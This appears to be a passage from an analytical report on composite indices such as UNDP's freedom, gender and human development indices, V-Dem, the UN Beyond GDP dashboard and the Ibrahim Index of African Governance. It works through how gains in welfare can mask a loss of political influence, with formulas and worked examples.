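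UNDP tried again the next year with a political freedom index. UNDP's *Political freedom and human development* (1992) argued that development "becomes a mockery" if people are not free to make choices. The index covered five freedoms, and experts scored each country from 1 to 10. This time UNDP did not publish each country's scores.

That annoyed the other side, including the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that had welcomed the first index. Gacek (1991), in *U.N. Report Links World Poverty to Lack of Freedom*, took it as confirmation that the world's poorest countries were also the least free. A year later, the Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Report Backtracks on Link Between Freedom and Development* complained that UNDP had watered the index down.

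Neither index appeared again. UNDP's *Using Indicators for Human Rights Accountability*, a chapter of its 2000 report, gave three reasons:

- Both indices rested on judgements and not on countable facts.
- UNDP had published no data or examples with them, so readers could not understand the judgements.
- Nobody could tell why a country had scored 4 and not 5, so the scores gave campaigners nothing specific to demand.

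These are good reasons to publish more detail, but weaker reasons to stop. V-Dem also relies on experts, and it publishes their ratings for each question and country. UNDP's reasons are all technical, whereas the draft resolution denied that UNDP had the right to measure freedom at all. It is hard to know how much each objection mattered.

A separate index is easy to remove. UNDP could drop its measures of freedom without changing any country's HDI, and most HDI readers would not have noticed. If freedom had been a fourth dimension of the HDI, removing it would have changed every score. But hostile governments might then have attacked the HDI itself, and Haq could have lost both the HDI and its measure of freedom.

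### Women's welfare and women's power

In 1995 UNDP published two separate indices about women. The Gender-related Development Index lowered a country's HDI to reflect gaps between women and men in health, schooling and income. The Gender Empowerment Measure measured women's share of seats in parliament, their share of managerial and professional jobs, and their earned income. With both indices, a reader could spot a country where women lived long and went to school but held few positions of power.

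The empowerment measure was an arithmetic mean of three scores. For seats and jobs, UNDP took the harmonic mean of women's and men's shares and divided it by 50%, so equal shares scored 1. For income, it placed women's and men's earnings on a scale from $100 to $40,000 and then took the harmonic mean of the two. The income score therefore depended on how much people earned as well as on how equal women's and men's earnings were. The table compares two invented countries, each with as many women as men.

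| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of seats | 50% | 20% |
| Women's share of managerial and professional jobs | 50% | 30% |
| Women's and men's average earnings | $2,000 and $2,000 | $24,000 and $36,000 |
| Score for seats | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Score for jobs | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Score for income | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Gender Empowerment Measure | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The rich country comes out ahead, although women there have less power than men on every line. The economists Kalpana Bardhan and Stephan Klasen criticised the measure in 1999, and one of the main complaints about it was that a poor country could not score well however equal it was. UNDP used the level of income on the grounds that money gives a woman economic power whether or not her husband has as much. But an index builder who wants to compare women's power with men's can use women's share of earnings, which gives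 the poor country a score of 1.00 and the rich one 0.81.

The empowerment measure was separate in name, but it included average income as an indicator. Anyone who builds an index of influence today will be tempted to include income too, because it is a plausible sign of bargaining power and good data on it already exist.

In 2010 UNDP replaced the pair with the Gender Inequality Index, which merged empowerment with reproductive health and work. A low score on this index means little inequality. UNDP calculates it in four steps:

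1. Score women's health as the square root of (10 ÷ maternal deaths per 100,000 births) × (1 ÷ births per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19). Men get a health score of 1.
2. Score each sex on empowerment as the square root of its share of seats times its share of adults with secondary education. The score for work is the share of each sex in the labour force.
3. Take the geometric mean of the three scores for women and for men, and then the harmonic mean of those two results.
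4. Divide this by the score the country would have if women and men both had its average score in each dimension, and subtract the result from 1.

In the next table, women and men have equal schooling and equal rates of work, so only health and seats affect the index.

| | Maternal deaths | Teenage births | Women's share of seats | Gender Inequality Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country, before | 400 | 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
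| Poor country, after | 200 | 50 | 20% | 0.45 |
| Rich country | 10 | 5 | 20% | 0.07 |

In the first row, women have half the seats in parliament, yet the index still shows a great deal of inequality. Iñaki Permanyer examined the index in 2013 and objected that it mixes comparisons between the sexes with figures that exist only for women. He also found that it penalised poor countries. Maternal deaths matter a great deal, but men have no equivalent figure, so the index in effect compares a poor country's maternal deaths with those under an ideal health service.

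The second row is an example of masking. Women's share of seats drops from a half to a fifth, yet the index improves because fewer women die in childbirth. Readers of the 1995 pair would have seen women's power fall, because the empowerment measure did not include maternal health.

### Offsetting inside an index of influence

An index that leaves out welfare can still let one kind of influence make up for another. The Human Freedom Index counted the rights a country respected, so a country that abolished competitive elections could recover the lost point by respecting another right on the list.

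V-Dem's electoral democracy index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression. The index is the average of their weighted sum and their product. In the sum, elected officials and suffrage each have a weight of 1/8, and the other three each have a weight of 1/4.

index = ½ × (weighted sum) + ½ × (product)

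The index includes the product because one component can be worth little without another. Suppose a government starts tampering with elections while the press and associations become somewhat freer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suffrage | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean elections | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Freedom of association | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.60 | 0.70 |
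| Weighted sum | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Product | 0.216 | 0.245 |
| Electoral democracy index | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The index rises while elections become less clean. Both halves of the formula rise, so using only the product would not have prevented this. Using only the product matters more in extreme cases. A country with perfect scores on everything except clean elections, where it scores 0, gets 0.375, about the same as a country that scores 0.64 on all five components. With the product alone it would get 0, as Goertz would want.

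V-Dem publishes the five components along with the index, so a careful reader can find the fall in clean elections. But an index builder who separates influence from welfare to prevent masking has to decide how far to take the separation. Voting, bargaining at work and shaping a culture are all forms of influence, and a single index of influence can hide the loss of any one of them.

UNDP's Human Development Report Office commissioned *Agency for Sustainable Development* (Patil and Rovenskaya, 2024), which divides people's power to act into four types. Primary agency is the pursuit of basic needs, and economic agency is the pursuit of material wants beyond those needs. Socio-political agency includes taking part in society's decisions. Sustainable agency means deliberately improving the lives of others, including future generations. Patil and Rovenskaya find the first two types much easier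 to measure than the last two, and recommend combining numbers with qualitative descriptions rather than using a single indicator.

If good data exist only for the material types of agency, an average of all four types will mostly reflect how well people can feed themselves and buy things. The average would then be close to a welfare index.

### The argument for a dashboard

A dashboard takes the separation further. The best-known case for one is the 2009 report of a commission that the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi led for the French government. It listed eight dimensions of well-being, including "political voice and governance". The commission thus treated having a say as part of well-being, a broader concept than welfare as this report uses the word.

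Their most quoted argument concerns sustainability. A driver needs to know how fast the car is going and how much fuel is left, and a gauge that added the two would be useless. The comparison also works for welfare and influence, at least if lost influence is hard to regain. Welfare this year is like the speed, and influence is more like the fuel because people need it to defend their welfare later.

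The commission wanted statistical offices to publish the data people would need to build different indices of quality of life according to their own values, so it did not reject composite indices altogether. But it opposed merging measures of present well-being with measures of the prospects for keeping it.

In a 2010 paper, Ravallion more broadly criticized what he called "mashup indices", composite indices whose makers are largely free to pick the components and weights, with little guidance from theory or practice. GDP also adds up very different things, but statisticians can use market prices as weights. There is no legal market in votes, so index makers have to find another way to weight influence. Ravallion also doubted that a single number helps anyone decide what to do. A minister who learns that her country has dropped six places must still look at the separate components to find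 out why.

This seems right about ministers, but less so about voters and journalists, who mostly want to know whether things are getting better. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, accepts that a dashboard cannot clearly show this when one indicator improves and another gets worse.

The economist Kate Raworth designed the doughnut framework to be readable without a score. It is a ring whose inner edge marks the minimum that everyone needs, with a segment for each need, including political voice. The outer edge marks environmental limits. A shortfall in political voice appears as a coloured wedge in that segment, and better nutrition cannot make the wedge smaller.

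Raworth and Andrew Fanning updated the framework in their 2025 paper, *Doughnut of Social and Planetary Boundaries Monitors a World Out of Balance* (cited in Atiq and Bizikova), with 35 indicators for the years 2000 to 2022. Political voice still has its own segment.

Even here, a summary can hide a loss of influence. Raworth and Fanning describe overall progress with medians. Suppose five needs have shortfalls of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the population, with political voice at 50%. If the shortfall in political voice grows to 90%, the median is still 30%. The drawing would show the change clearly, but readers of a newspaper that printed only the median would not see it.

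The indicator behind a segment can also be crude. In the 2017 version, Raworth measured political voice by the share of the world's people living in countries that scored 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Like any floor, this cut-off did not register losses above it. If India crossed it, more than a sixth of humanity would be counted as gaining or losing political voice in a single year.

### What the UN expert group chose

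In 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group, whose members included Stiglitz, to recommend a limited set of indicators that go beyond GDP. The group's report, presented in May 2026, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators in four parts: foundational principles, current well-being, equity and inclusion, and sustainability and resilience.

None of the 31 measures voting, political participation or civil liberties. The closest are these:

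| Part of the dashboard | Indicator | Data, according to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People who felt discriminated against or harassed in the past year | About 50% of countries, every two years |
| Quality of institutions | People satisfied with their last experience of public services | 18% of countries |
| Institutional capital | People who have confidence in the civil services | 56% of countries, most recently for 2022 |

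A government could do well on all three while people lost their say over it. Visitors would be satisfied with an efficient and courteous office even if nobody could vote out the officials in charge. Reported confidence in officials may even rise where criticism is dangerous, because people are careful about what they tell an interviewer.

The omission is surprising, because the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP writes that concentrated wealth is "quietly limiting the voice of ordinary people" and counts civic and political rights among the foundations of progress. Its report suggests some reasons. The group restricted the dashboard to outcomes and classed effective and inclusive governance as an "enabler", which helps to produce well-being. Many people it consulted warned against indicators that were politically sensitive or had disputed methods. The group also called on civil society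 and universities to analyse human rights and governance, where governments may have a conflict of interest.

That division of labour is defensible, since few governments would report honestly that their people had lost influence. A UN body's caution is also understandable after the dispute of 1991. But the official dashboard is the one ministers will present to parliaments, and it would not show the loss.

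The group could not agree on a headline score either, but it described two options. The first would adjust household income per person for inequality. The second would also reduce the result when health, environmental quality or some other dimension fell short of a benchmark. Neither includes influence, although the second could take in more dimensions. If influence were added to it and a poor result on influence cut the score by 10%, a rise in income of just over 11% would restore the score. Anyone who looked at the separate adjustments would see the loss, but income gains could still offset it in the headline score.

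Governments disagree as well. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted one composite index, according to a paper that followed more than 160 submissions and that the United Nations (2026) summarised in September. The talks are heading towards a General Assembly resolution. At a meeting covered by IISD, George Gray Molina of UNDP said that some people had hoped the expert group would produce a single index, and that one could still evolve later.

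### The attention that one number gets

Sen has described how Haq persuaded him to help create the HDI. Sen thought a single number was too crude for something as complicated as human development. Haq replied that only a number of the same "vulgarity" as national income could compete with it. He expected people to look politely at a long set of tables and then go back to using GDP.

Haq was right about the attention. In 1998, two Brazilian government think tanks used the HDI's method to score all 4,500 of the country's municipalities and published the results as an atlas on CD-ROM. According to UNDP, newspapers asked why neighbouring towns ranked so differently, and the state of Minas Gerais used the data to redistribute sales tax revenue towards municipalities with low scores. UNDP had helped produce the atlas and so had an interest in praising it, but the change in tax distribution was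 a policy effect, not just publicity.

Long dashboards have a weaker track record. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP admits that earlier alternatives to GDP have had limited political traction. United Nations University argues that headline indices are critically important because a broad, fragmented collection of indicators often becomes a secondary priority and fails to steer decisions.

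The attention does not always help, though. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee found Canada responsible for religious discrimination because Ontario fully funded Roman Catholic schools but no other religious schools. Ontario refused to change its policy. Its premier pointed out that Canada ranked first on the HDI, and said he assumed that this covered "how we treat minority religious groups as well". The HDI does not measure that, so he was using a high welfare score to dismiss a complaint about rights.

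This is only one case, but it shows how a misleading headline score can be used in an argument. A separate index of rights might have made the premier's answer harder to give, if journalists had known about it. Haq's point is about how many numbers people will pay attention to, and it doesn't require combining welfare and influence into one score. Two headline scores, always printed together, would be nearly as easy to report as one.

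### Picking favourites and missing overlaps

A government with 31 indicators to choose from can nearly always find good news. Suppose each indicator is equally likely to get better or worse, independently of the rest. The chance that at least ten improve is over 98%, which would give the government plenty to publicize. With only two indicators, there is a one in four chance that neither improves and the government has no good news to report.

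Governments can also choose which indicators to include. The expert group wants each country to adapt the dashboard to its own priorities. At a UN event in July 2026, speakers said that Mexico had mapped 21 of the 31 indicators and that Britain tracked 59 of its own. These differences may have good reasons, such as missing data. But the same freedom would let a government leave out an indicator of influence just as it began to fall.

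Composite indices don't prevent cherry-picking, since the Ontario premier chose a flattering index instead of a flattering indicator. But they make it harder to ignore a bad result in one dimension, because it at least lowers the score.

The other objection is that separate averages cannot show who is losing what. The two towns below have 100 people each.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People without health care | 40 | 40 |
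| People without a say | 40 | 40 |
| People without either | 40 | 0 |
| People with both | 60 | 20 |

A dashboard of averages would look the same for Town A, where the people who most need a clinic have no way to demand one, and Town B, where everyone without health care at least has a vote. An arithmetic or geometric mean of each town's averages would also miss this difference, which is a reason to count deprivations person by person, as Alkire and Foster do.

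The 2009 commission asked for surveys that cover several dimensions of the same person's life, which such a count requires. The UN expert group put a multidimensional poverty index on its dashboard for this reason. The global version of that index has no indicator of influence, so someone would still have to add questions about how much say people have to the household survey.

### Rules for using a dashboard

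One way to make a dashboard harder to ignore is to pick a few headline figures. Italy's statistical office tracks well over a hundred indicators of well-being, including voter turnout, and since 2016 the law has required the government to discuss a short list in its budget documents. An expert committee chose twelve indicators, and the one for politics and institutions is the length of civil court cases. This figure is useful but has little to do with whether people can influence the government, so the short list leaves influence out of what ministers must discuss.

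Budgets are still a sensible place for the figures. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concludes that measures of well-being last when governments build them into routine work, and cites reports to parliament in the Netherlands and well-being budgets in Ireland and New Zealand. The group does not compare these countries with similar ones that left their dashboards out of the budget, so the evidence that routine use made the measures last is fairly weak.

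A fixed display order would stop a government from moving influence to an appendix in a bad year, because influence would always come second on the first page, straight after welfare. The doughnut prevents this by giving every need its own place in the ring. The expert group's minimum reporting standard would also help, because it asks countries to publish each indicator's trend and to document any break in the series or change of method.

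Targets and alerts work best when people agree on them before seeing the results. In the 1990s, after consulting opposition parties and civil society, Bolivia's government set yearly benchmarks for 17 indicators up to 2002. Thailand set more than 30 for children's rights. UNDP recommends benchmarks that are specific, have a deadline and can be checked independently. It also warns that pressure to meet a target can lead officials to falsify figures, so it wants monitors to be separate from the people they monitor. This matters even more if lenders start using such figures to decide who gets cheap loans, as the expert group proposes.

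Since 2011, the European Union has monitored economic imbalances by publishing a scoreboard of indicators, each with a threshold fixed in advance, without merging them into one score. When a country crosses thresholds, the European Commission considers whether to investigate further. A similar rule for influence could require a government to explain itself in parliament whenever an independent estimate of human influence fell more than 0.05 below its level in a fixed starting year.

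Such alerts should cover only a few indicators. If each indicator had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year, a dashboard of 31 independent indicators would produce at least one false alarm in about 80% of years, and people would soon stop paying attention. With three indicators, that would fall to about 14%.

Someone also has to act on the alert. For years, Germany's current account surplus exceeded the EU's threshold. The Commission investigated and made recommendations, but it never began the stage of the procedure that can lead to fines, for Germany or any other member state.

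## How much welfare gain hides how much lost influence

A publisher who combines influence and welfare into one score can calculate in advance how large a loss of influence the score could hide. The answer depends on the starting scores, how far influence falls, how much weight influence has and which mean the publisher uses.

### The break-even formula

The generalised mean, whose power p sets how much low scores count, also has a weighted form. Let i be the score for influence, w its weight, and y the score that every other dimension shares. The formula below is a two-score version of the one that da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, give for any number of dimensions:

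M = (w·i^p + (1 − w)·y^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p is 1 for the arithmetic mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean, i^w × y^(1 − w), replaces it there.

The break-even gain is the rise in the other dimensions that leaves the score unchanged after a given fall in influence. Let i' and y' be the later values. If the score is the same before and after, raising both sides to the power p removes the outer exponent:

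w·i'^p + (1 − w)·y'^p = w·i^p + (1 − w)·y^p

Solving for y' gives the score that the other dimensions must reach:

y' = (y^p + (w ÷ (1 − w)) × (i^p − i'^p))^(1/p)

The break-even gain is y' − y. For the geometric mean, the same steps work with logarithms:

w·ln i' + (1 − w)·ln y' = w·ln i + (1 − w)·ln y

y' = y × (i ÷ i')^(w ÷ (1 − w))

Both solutions depend on the weight only through the ratio w ÷ (1 − w). This ratio is 1 when influence is one of two equally weighted dimensions and 1/9 when it is one of ten.

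### When influence halves

Suppose every dimension starts at 0.60 and influence halves to 0.30. The table shows the score each other dimension must reach to keep the index at 0.60, if they all rise equally.

| Rule | Influence is one of 2 dimensions | One of 4 | One of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.633 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 1.20 | 0.756 | 0.648 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | none is enough | 0.90 | 0.675 |
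| p = −2 | none is enough | none is enough | 0.735 |
| Minimum | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough |

If welfare and influence both start at 0.60 and influence falls to 0.30, whether a rise in welfare can hide the loss depends on the mean. Under the arithmetic mean, a large but possible rise, to 0.90, hides it. Under the geometric mean, welfare would have to reach 1.20, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the score must fall. Under the harmonic mean, no rise would be enough even on an unlimited scale. The reciprocal of 0.30 is 3.33, which already equals the sum of the two original reciprocals of 1.67, so welfare's reciprocal would have to be zero.

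With ten dimensions, modest gains can hide the loss under every mean in the table except the minimum. The gain needed is 0.033 under the arithmetic mean, 0.048 under the geometric mean and 0.075 under the harmonic mean. On UNDP's scale for life expectancy, these equal about two, three and five years.

Ordinary progress could produce welfare gains large enough to hide a halving of influence. The global HDI rose by about 0.005 a year before 2020. If nine welfare dimensions rose at that pace, they would offset the halving after about seven years under the arithmetic mean, ten under the geometric mean and fifteen under the harmonic mean. If the index had only one welfare dimension alongside influence, it would take sixty years even under the arithmetic mean.

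The gains can be uneven. Under the arithmetic mean, one of the nine could rise from 0.60 to 0.90 while the other eight stayed the same. Under the geometric mean, at least two would have to rise, for example one to 1.00 and another to 0.72. Under the harmonic mean, at least three would, for example two to 1.00 and one to 0.75.

A negative enough power p would stop welfare gains from hiding lost influence. If all scores start equal and influence is then halved, no gain elsewhere can offset the loss in an index with 2^|p| or fewer equally weighted dimensions. That limit is two dimensions at p = −1 and four at p = −2. An index with ten dimensions would need a power of about −3.3. At p = −3, raising the other nine scores to 0.99 would still hide the loss.

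### How far influence can fall

The same equation gives the lowest level influence can reach without lowering the index, if everything else improves as much as the scale allows. The next table again starts all scores at 0.60, then raises every dimension except influence to 1.

| Rule | Influence is one of 2 dimensions | One of 4 | One of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
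| Harmonic mean | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If a ten-dimension index uses a geometric mean, people could lose 99% of their measured influence before the score dropped below its starting level. With an arithmetic mean, they could lose all of it and the index would still rise from 0.60 to 0.90.

Like UNDP, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces zeros with a small number. It uses the generalised mean to score AI models across several domains of general intelligence, calls p the "compensability exponent", and sets the lowest possible score at one millionth. In the example with ten dimensions, entering one millionth for influence lowers the geometric mean from 0.60 to 0.25. Entering 0.01 instead raises it to 0.63, so the index would rise even though the country's people had lost all their influence.

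### Weight against the choice of mean

In this example, the weight given to influence matters more than the choice of mean. Going from two dimensions to ten cuts the break-even gain under the arithmetic mean from 0.30 to 0.033. With ten dimensions, switching to the harmonic mean raises the break-even gain only to 0.075. An arithmetic mean that gives influence half the weight therefore protects it much better than a harmonic mean that gives it a tenth, even though the harmonic mean has the stricter formula.

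Weighting every indicator equally can dilute influence much further. The index of progress towards the United Nations' development goals in *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* has 166 equally weighted indicators, 57 of which (34%) concern the environment. If influence had only one of the 166 indicators and it halved from 0.60 to 0.30, the others would have to rise by only 0.002 under the arithmetic mean, or 0.003 under the geometric mean, to offset this. If influence had 57 indicators and all of them halved, the rest would have to reach 0.76 under the arithmetic mean or 0.86 under the geometric mean.

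Da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested an index on invented data for ten countries. The index gives equal weight to five domains, which are carbon emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income. When they replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, no country moved by more than one place. When they kept the arithmetic mean but raised the combined weight of the two environmental domains from 40% to 50%, with smaller changes inside each group, three countries moved by two places. One of these, with good social results and the worst possible environmental scores, dropped from eighth to tenth, and another with the opposite profile rose from tenth to eighth. A test on ten invented countries can't show how often this happens in real indices.

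### Technology rankings under three rules

The OECD handbook's Technology Achievement Index provides counterevidence. The OECD also applied pairwise ranking to the 23 countries, with the same equal weights as the two means compared earlier, so the columns below differ only in their aggregation rule.

| Country | Arithmetic mean | Pairwise ranking | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5th | 9th | 16th |
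| Singapore | 8th | 12th | 18th |
| Norway | 12th | 6th | 11th |
| Belgium | 14th | 17th | 9th |
| France | 17th | 14th | 10th |

The handbook describes the geometric mean as an "in-between solution", stricter than the arithmetic mean but less strict than a non-compensatory rule. However, the geometric mean ranks 14 of the 23 countries, including South Korea, either higher or lower than both other methods do.

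The handbook also varied several choices at random and measured how much each contributed to the average shift in ranks. The aggregation rule alone explained about 25% of the variance in that shift, leaving out an indicator 15%, the choice of expert whose weights were used 7%, and the method of setting weights 4%. These figures seem to contradict the claim that weight matters more than the choice of mean.

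This is partly because the test removed at most one of eight indicators, so it never compared an index of two dimensions with one of ten, and because its aggregation rules included pairwise ranking as well as two means. The four choices also interact. When the handbook included each choice's interactions with the others, the scores were much closer together, at 0.43 for the aggregation rule, 0.44 for leaving out an indicator, 0.40 for the choice of expert and 0.33 for the weighting method.

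Some countries also began with very uneven scores. The worked case started every dimension at 0.60, where the means differ least. Suppose instead that influence starts at 0.10 and halves to 0.05, while the nine other dimensions start at 0.60. To offset the loss, those nine must rise to only 0.606 under the arithmetic mean, but to 0.648 under the geometric mean and an impossible 1.80 under the harmonic mean. The weight of influence matters most when people still have a fair amount of it, but the choice of mean can matter just as much or more when they have little left.

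### How the bounds change the answer

The bounds used to normalise influence also affect the break-even gain. Suppose an index measures influence by the share of a city's budget that residents decide by vote, and this share falls from 12% to 6%. The table shows the score that nine other dimensions, all starting at 0.60, must each reach to hide the fall.

| Bounds for the budget share | Influence score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
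|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 0.60 to 0.30 | 0.633 | 0.648 | 0.675 |
| 0% to 40% | 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.617 | 0.648 | 0.771 |
| 4% to 20% | 0.50 to 0.125 | 0.642 | 0.700 | 1.00 |

Doubling the maximum for influence halves the break-even welfare gain under the arithmetic mean and leaves it unchanged under the geometric mean. Under the harmonic mean, it more than doubles the gain, because the higher maximum lowers the influence score and low scores count for more. A builder who sets a demanding ideal for influence therefore protects it less with the arithmetic mean and more with the harmonic mean.

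Raising the minimum from 0% to 4% increases the break-even gain under all three means. The increase is largest under the harmonic mean, where the other nine dimensions would have to be perfect to hide the loss. But a minimum of 4% gives a city whose residents decide 4% of the budget the same score as one whose residents decide none of it, so any further loss would not change the index.

In the OECD handbook's random test, the choice of normalisation method explained almost none of the shift in ranks. The test compared min-max scaling with two alternatives but did not change any indicator's minimum or maximum, so it provides little evidence about how the choice of bounds affects ranks.

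### Stated weight and actual effect

The break-even gain describes changes within one country. In comparisons between countries, an indicator's effect on the ranking can be very different from its weight. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures this effect as the fraction by which the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if every country had the same value on that indicator. If the indicator and the index are linearly related, this fraction is the square of their correlation.

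They applied this measure to the 2009 HDI, which still used the arithmetic mean.

| Indicator | Stated weight | Reduction in variance if fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| School and university enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| GDP per head | 33% | 84% |

The reductions add up to more than 100% because the indicators are correlated. Enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same effect, since people in countries with high enrolment also tended to have long lives and high incomes. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

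Equal weights can also hide differences in how much each pillar affects an index. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five pillars, "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World", the same weight of 2/7. Holding the first constant across countries would have reduced the variance of the index scores by about two thirds, while holding the second constant would have reduced it by no more than about a tenth. Paruolo and colleagues attribute this gap to negative correlations between pillars, meaning that countries with high scores on some tended to have low scores on others.

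Their most relevant case is the 2008 Index of African Governance, which gave a 20% weight to each of five pillars, including one for participation and human rights. This pillar had no statistically significant correlation with those for safety, economic opportunity and human development. Holding participation fixed would have reduced the variance of the index by an estimated 44% using a straight-line fit, the smallest effect of the five, or 63% using a curved fit, the second largest. The estimate for the rule of law pillar was about 76% with either fit. Participation clearly affected the ranking, but the data do not show whether its effect was larger or smaller than its weight implied.

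Influence could have much less effect on an index with more welfare dimensions. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted dimensions whose scores are equally spread out. Nine measure welfare, and any two of these have a correlation of 0.7, slightly below the average of 0.74 among the four HDI indicators in 2009. The tenth, influence, is uncorrelated with the rest. Holding any one welfare dimension constant would then reduce the variance of the index by 72%, but holding influence constant would reduce it by less than 2%. The ranking would be much the same without influence.

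A narrow spread in influence scores has a similar result even without these correlations. If an index combines only welfare and influence with equal weights, and the standard deviation across countries is 0.20 for welfare and 0.05 for influence, influence accounts for about 6% of the index's variance. Min-max scaling does not prevent this, because it puts indicators on the same scale without making their scores equally spread out.

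### Choosing weights to match the intended effect

Paruolo and colleagues also give a method for finding the weights that would produce the effect an index builder wants. For the index with nine welfare dimensions, their method gives influence a weight of 42% and each welfare dimension about 6%, so that all ten would have the same effect on the ranking.

This would also make a loss of influence much harder to hide. If all scores again started at 0.60 and influence halved, the other nine would have to rise to 0.82 under the arithmetic mean to offset the loss, compared with 0.633 with equal weights. Under the geometric mean, they would have to rise to 0.997, nearly the top of the scale.

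Many readers would find it hard to accept a weight of 42% for one dimension out of ten, and the method does not always produce usable weights. Paruolo and colleagues applied it to five indices, and in four of them, including the African one, matching the stated importance would have required at least one negative weight. An index with a negative weight on health or schooling would fall when people became healthier or better educated.

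*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) gives a way to predict whether adjusting a weight will help. The method splits an indicator's effect on the index into the part due to its correlation with other indicators and the part that remains. If correlation accounts for nearly all of the effect, changing the weight may barely change the index. Changing the weight makes a real difference for an indicator of influence that moves independently of welfare.

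A negative correlation is a more serious problem because if welfare tends to be high where influence is low, the two cancel out and the index mostly reflects whichever varies more. Becker and colleagues regard this as a sign of a conceptual fault in the index. They cite the Sustainable Society Index, whose negative correlations led to the conclusion that its indicators should be shown on a scoreboard rather than combined into a single score.

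## African governance scores that rose while participation fell

The Ibrahim Index of African Governance (IIAG) averages welfare and influence into one score for each of Africa's 54 countries. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation publishes it every two years. In the edition of 31 October 2026, which covers 2016 to 2025, Africa's overall score rose slightly while participation fell more than any of the other 15 sub-categories.

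### How the Foundation calculates the score

The index has 96 indicators, which the Foundation groups into 16 sub-categories and four categories.

| Category | Sub-categories |
|---|---|
| Security & Rule of Law | Security & Safety; Rule of Law & Justice; Accountability & Transparency; Anti-Corruption |
| Participation, Rights & Inclusion | Participation; Rights; Inclusion & Equality; Women's Equality |
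| Foundations for Economic Opportunity | Public Administration; Business & Labour Environment; Infrastructure; Rural Economy |
| Human Development | Health; Education; Social Protection & Welfare; Sustainable Environment |

Participation, which covers elections and the freedom of civil society, comes closest to measuring human influence. Some indicators under rights, accountability and women's equality also bear on it. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *Constructing the 2017 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* defines governance as the political, social and economic goods and services that citizens have a right to expect from their state. Under this definition, fair elections and a reliable power supply are both things a state provides, which helps explain why the Foundation averages their scores.

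It first converts every figure to a scale from 0 to 100. According to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *Building the 2018 Ibrahim Index of African Governance*, 100 means the best score on the continent and not a perfect one. Then, as the Mo Ibrahim Foundation explained for its 2022 edition, it takes three arithmetic means in turn:

1. A sub-category's score is the average of its indicators.
2. A category's score is the average of its sub-categories.
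3. The overall score is the average of the four categories.

Kenya's results show that the overall score was still the arithmetic mean of the category scores in 2026. Kenyan Digest's *Kenya Ranks Among Africa’s Top Ten Governed Countries Despite Security Decline* lists category scores of 65.3, 62.4, 62.3 and 54, and an overall score of 61. The four category scores have an arithmetic mean of 61.0 and a geometric mean of 60.8.

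Each category has four sub-categories, so participation gets a sixteenth of the weight. Because all three steps use arithmetic means, gains elsewhere can fully offset a fall in participation.

### Africa's result in 2026

Africa's overall governance score rose 0.8 points, from 49.3 to 50.1, according to ABC Color's *África mejora su gobernanza en la última década* (2026). Participation fell by 5 points, which lowered the overall score by about 0.3. Infrastructure rose by 7.7 points, mostly because of mobile phones and internet access, which added about 0.5 to the overall score and more than offset the effect of the fall in participation.

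The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance Index Report* (2026) confirms that the loss was five points and the largest of the 16. Press accounts differ slightly on how many countries improved. ABC Color and Africanews' *Africa is suffering in an era of strongmen, says Mo Ibrahim* (2026) report 30 countries improving, 23 declining and one unchanged, while allAfrica (2026), carrying a Radio France Internationale interview, reports 31 improving and 23 declining. The higher figure probably includes the unchanged country.

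The category that contains participation fell by only 1 point. Within it, rights fell by over 2 points and inclusion and equality by 1.4. Together with participation, these three sub-categories lost more than 8 points in total. The fourth, women's equality, must have gained about 4.5 points for the category average to fall by only 1. Without women's equality, the category would have fallen by nearly 3 points. Some of the gain in women's equality may be a gain in influence, since the sub-category includes women's political power, but it also includes laws on violence against women, the second most improved of all 96 indicators.

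Afric Telegraph (2026) reports that economic opportunity improved in 44 countries, while participation, rights and inclusion declined in 31. Because the index covers only 54 countries, at least 21 must have gained economic opportunity while declining in participation, rights and inclusion.

### Benin

The contrast is much sharper in Benin. Its overall score rose by 2.6 points to 60.1, which put it 12th in Africa. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a Beninese newspaper, reports that Benin's economic foundations score rose by 12.3 points, the largest gain on the continent. Its participation score fell by 18.6 points, and the democratic elections indicator within that score fell by 36.3.

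| Part of the index | Change | Weight | Effect on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations for Economic Opportunity | +12.3 | 1/4 | +3.1 |
| Participation | −18.6 | 1/16 | −1.2 |
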